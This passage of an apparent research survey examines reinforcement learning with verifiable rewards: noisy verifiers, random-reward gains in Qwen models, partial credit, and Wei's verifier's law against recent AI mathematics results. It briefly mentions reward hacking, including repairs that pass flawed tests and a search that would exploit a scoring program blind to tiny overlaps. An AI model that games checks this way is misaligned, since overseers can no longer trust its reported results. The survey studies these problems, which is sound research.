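Test suites more often err by accepting incorrect code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models repair real bugs and existing tests check the repairs. The survey describes an automated attack that found faulty repairs that still passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. When a language model wrote new tests, 61.9% of them had the opposite defect and rejected the known correct repair.

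A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. An audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. The auditors had mechanical proof for only 398 of the findings.

Cai and colleagues measured both kinds of verifier on 500 answers to MATH-500. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none, while the language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. These counts are out of all 500 answers, correct and wrong together, so dividing them by 500 doesn't give ρ0 or ρ1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote the answers, gets about half of these problems right. If it did so here, the judge accepted roughly 70% of wrong answers and rejected roughly 30% of correct ones. Its Youden's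 index would then be close to zero, which is little better than chance.

They then trained four models with each verifier. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Rule, with correction for false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
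| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 43.1% |

The rule was better than the judge for every model. For the last column, the researchers sent about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second judge and used its verdicts to estimate the false-negative rate. This gave a further gain of about two points.

Better checkers don't always help this much. Gupta and Joshi mention one that was far more accurate than a standard rule but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

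The judge's column is harder to explain. If its verdicts were close to random, no model should have improved, but three did, all from the Qwen family.

### Random rewards that raised scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar but more extreme result in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards have a Youden's index of zero, so the noise formula predicts no improvement.

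According to all the proposed explanations, the rewards taught the model no mathematics, but the explanations differ on what raised the score. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to the limit on how far a token's probability can move in one step. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.90 can't reach the upper bound of 1.08, but it can reach the lower bound of 0.72. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, and the limit cuts off some of the downward pushes but none of the upward ones. Already probable tokens therefore become more probable.

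Qwen often writes out computer code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and performs better when it writes code. Training with spurious rewards made this behavior more common. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that Qwen had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a new set of problems that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Random rewards did little for Llama on MATH-500, or made it worse. Part of Qwen's gain from training may also be a recovery from an unsuitable prompt, because the untrained model scores much lower when its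 prompt uses the official chat format.

Contamination may not be the whole explanation. One study in the survey found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the bias from the limit is too small to act as a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limited updates mainly change how evenly the model spreads probability over possible continuations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts more weight on the starting model and the prompt. In one experiment, the model OLMo-2 was trained on strings of random tokens with random rewards, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. On this account, random rewards make a behaviour more usable if the model can already produce it in response to the prompt.

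Researchers still dispute the cause, but the finding weakens much of the other evidence. If random rewards can raise a score by 21 points, a similar rise under a noisy verifier doesn't show that the verifier was good enough. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. The 72.02% that Lv and colleagues reached with 40% of the rewards reversed also came from a Qwen model. Their Llama model, which collapsed at 30%, may better indicate how much noise training can tolerate. Researchers can check for this problem by also training a copy of the model on random rewards and testing both versions on problems published after the model was released.

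### Errors in measurement

A faulty verifier changes what a model learns if it is used in training, but in a benchmark it only makes the model's score misleading. The formula also applies to benchmarks, where p is the share of problems the model truly solves. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, a perfect model would score 70%, and a true improvement from 60% to 80% would appear as a rise from 46% to 58%.

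When the same check is used for both training and testing, it is hard to tell random errors from errors a model can exploit. In the survey's example of the Python tests that missed bugs, the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems with better tests changed by only 0.20.

Reported gains can also be wrong even when every verdict is right. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran published models under matched conditions and found that several well-known improvements shrank or disappeared. Some developers had averaged over many attempts, and others had used different prompts. For STILL-3-1.5B, the published score on the 2024 AIME papers differed from theirs by 7.87 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that some studies use too weak a baseline. They say a trained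 model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding those examples requires no training.

Scores can also be distorted when a model starts answering questions it used to leave unanswered. On a test of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning left only 103. On the questions both attempted, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had an accuracy of 12.5% and the related model 10.0%. A benchmark that counts only correct answers could still show progress, because a model that attempts a thousand more questions will get some of them right.

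## Graded reward and a first success to learn from

Wei's fifth property, continuous reward, matters most when every attempt in a group fails. If the verifier can rank the failures, the closest of sixteen wrong answers gets a higher reward than the rest, and the model can learn from the difference. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail marks over many examples, which makes small improvements in a model visible but can't replace a ranking of failed attempts.

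### What an average can rank

Suppose one version of a model solves 210 of 500 problems and the next solves 215. The average score rises from 42% to 43%, and a developer could use that difference to decide which version to keep. But if all sixteen attempts at one problem fail, the results on the other 499 problems don't show which attempt came closest.

Wei's remark makes more sense as a point about the pass rate. The average mark over a very large number of attempts at one problem is the pass rate, which changes smoothly as the weights change. A model whose pass rate rises from 0.0010 to 0.0011 has improved, but training uses only a few attempts at a time. In a group of sixteen, every attempt would usually fail both before and after the improvement.

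A group of G attempts contributes to training only if it contains both passes and failures. If the attempts are independent, all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and show that the chance is highest at p = 0.5. When p is very small, the chance is roughly G × p. The table gives the chance for groups of 16 and the average information in a single pass-or-fail result.

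| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Information per result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.01 bits |

Larger groups don't solve this problem. At a pass rate of 0.001, a group of 64 attempts has a 6.2% chance of including both successes and failures, but it uses four times as many attempts as a group of 16. The model needs about 1,000 attempts per success with either group size.

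*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model couldn't do the task at all. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a problem with no correct attempt also contributes nothing under three algorithms related to GRPO.

The last column of the table shows a second weakness of pass-or-fail marks, which is that each carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. A mark carries much less when one of the two results is nearly certain. An attempt by DeepSeek-R1-Zero could run to tens of thousands of tokens, yet the mark for whether its answer was right gave at most one bit. A score that counts how many of ten tests a program passes has eleven possible values and can carry up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, though the extra information may not be useful.

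### How partial credit can start the learning

A verifier that runs a test suite can easily give partial credit, by rewarding the share of tests passed instead of giving a 1 only when all of them pass. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles modelled on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence of colours. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

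Sun and colleagues then trained the model on 742 puzzles from this family with three different rewards:

- With a reward only for passing every test, the model learned nothing.
- With the share of tests passed as the reward, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled. Fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test.
- When they started with the share of tests and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward, the pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

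Partial credit apparently made a first success likely enough for the model to start learning from the all-or-nothing reward, though it didn't teach the model to solve the puzzles. Each step used 768 attempts, 16 on each of 48 puzzles. Even a pass rate of 0.01% would produce a success about every 13 steps, and a single success among 16 attempts has an advantage of +3.87.

This doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a program that passed every test.

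### Partial credit for the wrong steps

The share of tests passed can also lead a model away from the solution. Suppose a puzzle has ten test tapes and the program should reject seven of them. A program that rejects every robot passes seven tests, while one with the right idea and a serious bug might pass only five. In an invented group of eight attempts, none of which solves the puzzle, GRPO would give these advantages:

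| Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two that reject every robot | 0.7 | +1.30 |
| Two with the right idea and a bug | 0.5 | +0.65 |
| Four that don't run | 0 | −0.97 |

An all-or-nothing reward would have given every attempt an advantage of zero. Partial credit discourages programs that don't run, but it favours rejecting everything, which is a dead end, over the right idea. Later in training, when every program runs, a group might contain four attempts that reject everything and four that use the right idea. Rejecting everything then gets an advantage of +1 and the right idea gets −1, so training makes the right idea less probable. Switching to the all-or-nothing reward removes the incentive to reject everything, but it only helps if the model still tries the right idea sometimes.

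A developer might try to limit this risk by giving partial credit a small weight. Li and Shi write the reward as the outcome plus a weight β times a progress score. If all the attempts fail, the outcome is the same for each of them, and

variance of the reward = β² × variance of the progress score

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Li and Shi conclude that partial credit helps only if the attempts make different amounts of progress. But a small weight gives little protection in ordinary GRPO, where the absolute size of the reward doesn't affect the advantage, so β = 0.01 works practically the same as β = 1. The weight matters only in groups where some attempts succeed.

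Penalties for bad moves create differences in reward more reliably, since even a weak model makes some bad moves and avoids others. But the easiest way to avoid bad moves is to do nothing, and when Li and Shi trained with a penalty and no reward for the outcome, the success rate fell to zero in every run.

Other methods try to score each step of an attempt by testing where it leads. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested two of these on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network, which had ten branches of ten points each, to a named endpoint. One method restarted the model from each intermediate step and measured how often it reached the endpoint. The model never reached it, so every step got the same score.

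The other method had a different model finish from each step. When that model could solve 65% or 85% of the networks, the scores did differ between steps, but the model being trained often ended up repeating characters. A third method, which encouraged varied attempts, also failed. On a network with three branches of three points, where the model began with a pass rate of about 20%, all these methods worked, and so did plain reinforcement learning.

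Making half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five points, did work on the large networks without any change to the algorithm. Success on the easier networks changed the weights in a way that also raised the pass rate on the harder ones. Wei's "many examples" can therefore help through this kind of transfer rather than through averaging.

The easier problems had to require the same skill as the harder ones. When trained on networks with two branches, the model learned to explore only two, which is useless when there are ten. When trained on networks with five very short branches, it learned to look up the answer directly, without going back to try another branch. In both cases the model learned only the easy half of its training problems. Sun and colleagues found something similar with two equally difficult kinds of preparatory puzzle. Matching colour patterns helped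 the model find colour sequences later, but reading the colours as numbers didn't.

### A condition on the model as well as the task

Wei's list lacks OpenAI's condition that the model must already succeed occasionally. He does limit his claim to tasks that are "possible to solve", but this more naturally means that a solution can be found somehow than that the model in training can find it. For example, anyone can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, but a model that guesses will practically never find them. A nonzero pass rate is therefore a separate condition from Wei's five, at least when the reward is all or nothing.

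OpenAI's page gives two versions of the condition. Under the stricter one, a model that never gets the answer right can't improve. The looser one requires only that the model's scores fall between the lowest and highest possible. The Manufactoria puzzles show that the looser version is more accurate, because the model had never solved one but still learned from differences in how many tests its programs passed. The looser version is still incomplete, because a model that always gets exactly half marks meets it but has no differences in score to learn from.

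Sampling cannot prove that a pass rate is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues calculate that if 256 independent attempts all fail, the pass rate could still be as high as 1.16%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 17% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures, so a developer might still be able to train on the problem. But a pass rate of one in a million would also usually produce 256 failures, and training at that rate would be hopeless.

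Because the condition depends on the model, a task can become trainable without any change to its verifier. In 2026, a researcher gave 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at writing code to reproduce a 2018 experiment. In that experiment, two game-playing programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. One program argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and a small neural network decides after seeing six pixels. The researcher scored each attempt against 14 requirements.

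The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years before most attempts succeeded. Pass-or-fail grading makes the ability seem to appear suddenly, because almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, while all three by GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-4 built neither the network nor the game correctly. One of o1's three attempts was the first with a genuine version of the game, and some later attempts failed because of small errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. The researcher argues that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning, because the attempts were too far off for any check to separate them. By the time models wrote partly correct code, a grader could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones.

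The study used one task and one person's list of requirements, and three attempts are too few to measure a low pass rate. A model that succeeds a third of the time would fail all three attempts about 30% of the time. Later models may also have seen more discussion of the 2018 experiment in their training data. The study compared models but didn't train any of them on the task. Rising scores from one model to the next therefore don't show that sixteen attempts by a single model would have differed enough to learn from, or that rewarding the 14 requirements would have led to working code.

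### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If RLVR needs an occasional success to begin with, it might only make a model better at what it can already do. Researchers have disputed this since April 2025, when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

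For example, suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one solves only A.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the untrained models' successes in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 grade-school questions they checked. It would also have been quite likely to write the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of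 attempts.

The other side of the dispute relies on tasks that a model barely solves before reinforcement learning. ProRL (2025), a method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, is an early example. According to Sun and colleagues, it extended the range of two-dimensional letter puzzles a model could solve. Their own Manufactoria result is cleaner, because the puzzles were new and the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving nearly everything. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It could combine skills it had practised separately, succeeding on 60–70% of some new combinations, but it almost never succeeded when a simulation required a new kind of solution.

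*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RLVR creates new abilities by improving small steps that the model can already do. This is plausible because the success rates of the steps multiply. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, all ten succeed in about one attempt in 170,000. At 90% per step, the whole solution succeeds 35% of the time. Users would see this as a new ability, even though training only made existing skills more reliable. Training would have to improve the steps on easier problems first, since the full problem would almost never produce a reward.

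Cai, Fang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with five models and three mathematics tests. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 points. Results ranged widely, from a loss of 18.2 points for a Llama model on MATH-500 to a gain of 24.4 for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME papers. They then used a three-round curriculum. In each round they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 solutions from a stronger model, and continued with reinforcement learning. This raised the average by 9.8 points. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a problem 256 times, 226 became solvable, while 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were.

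The stronger model's solutions may account for much of the improvement, because the study didn't test using them without reinforcement learning. The starting scores also look low. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 with one attempt per problem, while another group measured 76% for the related Qwen3-8B-Base. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model making better use of the prompt or the available length.

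*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines what training changes by comparing Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the untrained model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to recover 35% of the gain.

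The untrained model could evidently do most of the reasoning itself once something steered it at a few points. This fits Yue and colleagues' view, but RLVR did more than make likely answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested whether that alone would help by using a sampling method that favours answers the untrained model was already likely to give, and found no consistent gain on AIME. The method also left more answers unfinished, so the test may understate what the untrained model can do.

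With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, which suggests that training had made its attempts somewhat less varied. All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The results so far suggest that ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it can already sometimes solve, and that a model can learn to solve new problems when partial credit, easier problems or a few borrowed solutions help it reach a first success.

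## Will every solvable and checkable task be solved?

Partial credit and easier problems can bring a model to its first success, but nothing guarantees that they will. Wei's law makes no allowance for this. His argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* takes only a few sentences and runs roughly as follows:

- Deep learning has managed to optimize virtually anything that people could measure.
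- Anyone who can verify solutions to a task can build a reinforcement learning environment for it.
- Training in such an environment is enough to solve any task that can be solved.
- So AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

Wei's conclusion depends on the assumption that training is enough, though he never says so outright. He predicts that problems with all five properties will be solved within a few years of July 2025, and that deadline hasn't passed.

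### From a check to a solution

A model can improve on a measure without coming close to solving the task. In Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment, training on partial credit alone raised the score but produced almost no working programs. A score can also rise through reward hacking. The history of deep learning suggests that developers can usually raise a score, but Wei's claim holds only if they can raise it far enough to solve the task.

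A check alone doesn't make a useful training environment. A developer can write an unproved conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and have an almost perfect verifier. But if every attempt fails, the developer has to train the model on other problems, which it sometimes solves, and hope that the skill carries over to the conjecture. A better check on the conjecture wouldn't make the skill more likely to carry over.

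Whether the argument holds may depend on what "possible to solve" means. If a task counts as solvable only when this kind of training can solve it, the law is true but nearly uninformative, because any failure would just show that the task wasn't solvable. If a task counts as solvable whenever a solution exists, the law implies that AI will prove every theorem that has a proof short enough for a computer to check, which is a very strong claim.

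An intermediate reading of "solvable" is that people could solve the task with reasonable effort. But that leaves out the unsolved scientific problems that Wei finds most exciting, because nobody knows in advance which of them have a solution. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, has a benchmark of open problems whose solutions are objects a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) estimates that 10–40% of those problems are unsolvable because no such object exists. If models never solved a third of them, Wei could still say that third was unsolvable.

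### Prime factorization

Keles tentatively predicted that language models can succeed in every domain with a perfect oracle. In a sequel, Keles takes this back and offers prime factorization as a counterexample. The task is to find the primes that multiply to a given number, and checking an answer only requires multiplying them.

For example, 8051 is 83 × 97. A computer can check thousands of proposed factors at once without error, but a wrong guess gives no sign of how close it is to a factor. Dividing 8051 by 82, which is next to a factor, leaves a remainder of 15, while dividing by 50, which is far from both factors, leaves a remainder of only 1. Keles argues that games and programming are different because two attempts can be compared, so practice keeps producing information. He changes his slogan to "Verifiable Progress is the Limit".

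One objection is that a model could learn to divide and then carry out a known factoring method step by step. Keles replies that this is not what people mean when they say a model gets better at a task, since a model that improves at chess learns patterns, not the search procedure of a chess program. A simpler reply would have been that the known methods are too slow for large numbers, however well a model executes them. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on this slowness and commonly uses 617-digit numbers.

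He goes too far in claiming that nobody has found anything essentially better than brute force. Trying every possible factor of a 617-digit number could take around 10^308 divisions. The number field sieve, the best known method for numbers of this size, would need roughly 10^35 steps, which is far fewer but still too many to carry out in practice.

Factorization counts against the short form of Wei's law, which requires only that a task be solvable and easy to verify. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorization that is easy to check, yet there is little reason to expect that practice at guessing would teach a model to factor large numbers. This objection doesn't apply to the form with five properties, because that form also requires continuous reward, which factorization lacks.

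A developer can make factoring problems by multiplying known primes, then rank wrong answers by how many digits they get right. A model trained on this ranking could learn that the last digits of the two factors of 8051 must multiply to a number ending in 1, but it would probably stall after that unless there is a further pattern that mathematicians have missed. For a score that ranks attempts to be useful in training, the better attempts must also be closer to a solution in a way that the model can build on, a requirement missing from Wei's list.

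The developer can also change the task and ask for a faster factoring program instead of the factors. Running time then provides a continuous reward. AI systems have recently helped with this kind of work, though so far the public results are modest:

- Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes how an Anthropic researcher factored a 270-digit number in September 2026 with the help of the company's model Claude. Claude coordinated the computing and didn't discover a new algorithm.
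- Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor the 309-digit numbers in older RSA keys. Keys with 617 digits remain secure.
- On 25 November 2026 Google published a paper by Cogentic, a system of agents based on its Gemini 4 model. As Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains, it claims to improve the proven limit on factoring time that two mathematicians established in 1992.

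Cogentic's result is a good example of the distance between a mathematical advance and a solved task. Mathematicians write such limits as

L[a, c] = e^(c × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1 − a))

where N is the number to factor. With a = 1, the time grows exponentially with the number of digits, and with a = 0 only polynomially, which is what computer scientists usually mean by efficient. The limit from 1992 is L[1/2, 1] and the new one is L[1/3, 105]. The smaller value of a wins in the end, but the 105 is very costly. For a 617-digit number the old formula gives about 10^44 steps and the new one about 10^1,900, if you ignore the smaller terms that both leave out. The new formula gives the lower figure only for numbers with more than about 18 trillion digits. The number field sieve already appears to run in time L[1/3, 1.9], but nobody had proved a limit with a = 1/3 without relying on unproven assumptions.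 Google hadn't yet released the Lean files for the proof when it published the paper.

In the same week, rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic could factor numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI、Anthropic 傳突破 RSA 加密技術* (2026), they started with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who later said he wasn't sure which kind of encryption the companies' results concerned. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that neither company had commented by 30 November. If the rumours were true, Keles's counterexample would instead be evidence for the short form of the law. Keles allowed for this, since his argument assumes that models won't find patterns that people have missed.

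### What solved benchmarks can show

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved them so far. But he says that a benchmark lacking any of his first four properties would struggle to become popular, which undermines this evidence.

Suppose 100 of 200 tasks are easy to check, and AI masters 60 of those and 60 of the others. Checkability then makes no difference. But if researchers build benchmarks only for the tasks that are easy to check, the record will show 60 solved benchmarks, all for easily checked tasks. Someone looking at that record could infer Wei's law even though it is false in this case. To test the law, researchers would also have to measure progress on the other 100 tasks, for instance by paying experts to compare the work of older and newer models.

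Benchmark designers also tend to pick tasks that current models fail but that seem within reach, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero for ten years is of little use. This makes benchmark tasks more likely to be solved than checkable tasks in general.

Selection also affects research mathematics. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that two earlier benchmarks of open problems left these out and kept only problems whose solutions a program can check. Even then, Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers didn't recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

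Wei's claim that ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability has even less support, since he offers no measurements. The results on noise and partial credit look more like thresholds. Rad and colleagues' theory has a threshold at a Youden's index of zero, and the Manufactoria pass rate jumped after a long delay.

### Searching for one answer

Wei's best public example is AlphaEvolve, and his hexagon-packing problem shows how it works. An arrangement of the 11 small hexagons can be described with 33 numbers, two coordinates and an angle for each hexagon. A short program can check that no two of them overlap and calculate how large the outer hexagon has to be. If the small hexagons have sides of length 1, the outer side can't be shorter than √11, or about 3.32, because the outer hexagon's area must be at least the total area of the small ones.

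With invented lengths, the search works like this:

1. A person writes the scoring program and a simple starting program that produces a valid arrangement, say with an outer side of 4.20.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its store, shows it to a language model together with its score, and asks for a better version.
3. It runs the new program and scores the result. If two hexagons overlap, the attempt fails. If they don't and the outer side is 4.15, the new program has made progress.
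4. It adds the new program to the store and returns to step 2. It mostly picks programs with good scores, but keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

AlphaEvolve's search improves a collection of programs but leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so the model is no better at packing hexagons at the end than it was at the start. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that a fast, graded check helps a search, but only indirect evidence for Wei's law, which is about training.

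Search and RLVR need different things from a task. A trick that only works for 11 hexagons is useful in a search but would be a failure in RLVR. One success in a million attempts is also enough for a search, but in a training run with groups of sixteen attempts, almost no group would contain one. A search can also work with a worse verifier. If the scoring program overlooks tiny overlaps, AlphaEvolve will probably exploit this, but a person can examine the winning arrangement closely, fix the program and start again, which isn't possible for the millions of attempts in a training run.

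It is also unclear when such a problem counts as solved. If a new record is enough, Wei's forecast will probably come true. If AI also has to prove that its hexagon is the smallest possible, the task no longer has a graded reward, because a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof.

### Mathematics since July 2025

Mathematics has produced the most striking results since Wei wrote his essay. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, another Epoch AI benchmark, consists of research-level problems whose authors know the answers. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026. The two sets aren't identical. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes corrections to 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the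 early scores were probably somewhat too low, but no plausible correction would explain a rise this large.

The answers are marked only right or wrong, so these problems have only four of Wei's properties and his deadline doesn't apply to them. AI still solved them within 14 months, so progress on this benchmark was faster than his prediction required.

Progress on problems that nobody had solved is harder to judge. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. All were open in August 2026. To solve one, a model has to write a Lean proof that either proves or disproves the conjecture. The task is therefore impossible only if Lean's axioms can't settle the conjecture either way, which makes it much harder to explain a failure by saying that the task was impossible.

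Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the official results. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Over all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, it solved five.

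| Subject of the conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Graphs that are almost bipartite | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| How many edges a graph can have without a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

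Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. That is only about three attempts each, too few to rule out a success rate like those in the last two rows. By 29 October, the total number of conjectures solved had reached 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a large release by OpenAI earlier that month. This total includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help, so it can't be compared with the 2 in the official run. But the conjectures were as easy to check in October as in August, so something else must explain the difference, such as a better model or more computing.

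Requiring a Lean proof makes the check more reliable but the task harder. A model can find a correct proof and still score zero because it can't formalize it. When an OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in the year, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had formalized yet.

Models did much better on problems whose proofs people had to grade by hand. For the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, and thirty experts reviewed the proofs that four AI systems wrote. Adamczewski and Bloom report that at least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems. These problems were harder to check than the Erdős conjectures but presumably easier to solve, which apparently mattered more.

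### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The October release contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model, covering 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro.

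Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this isn't a success rate. A group can contain several results, and OpenAI published only those it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve, so nobody can tell whether they were harder to check, harder to solve or impossible. A test of Wei's law would need that information.

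Checking has also been slower than writing. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, or roughly 156 of 372 if each group has one main result. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release because a sign error had invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company revised another 14.

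Mathematicians have to read the results without a Lean proof to check them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of these results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. When a model takes three hours to write a proof that experts need months to check, mathematics resembles Wei's essay example, where checking takes longer than writing.

Lean doesn't remove all of this work. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper's argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution. But people who want to understand that solution can't rely on the paper.

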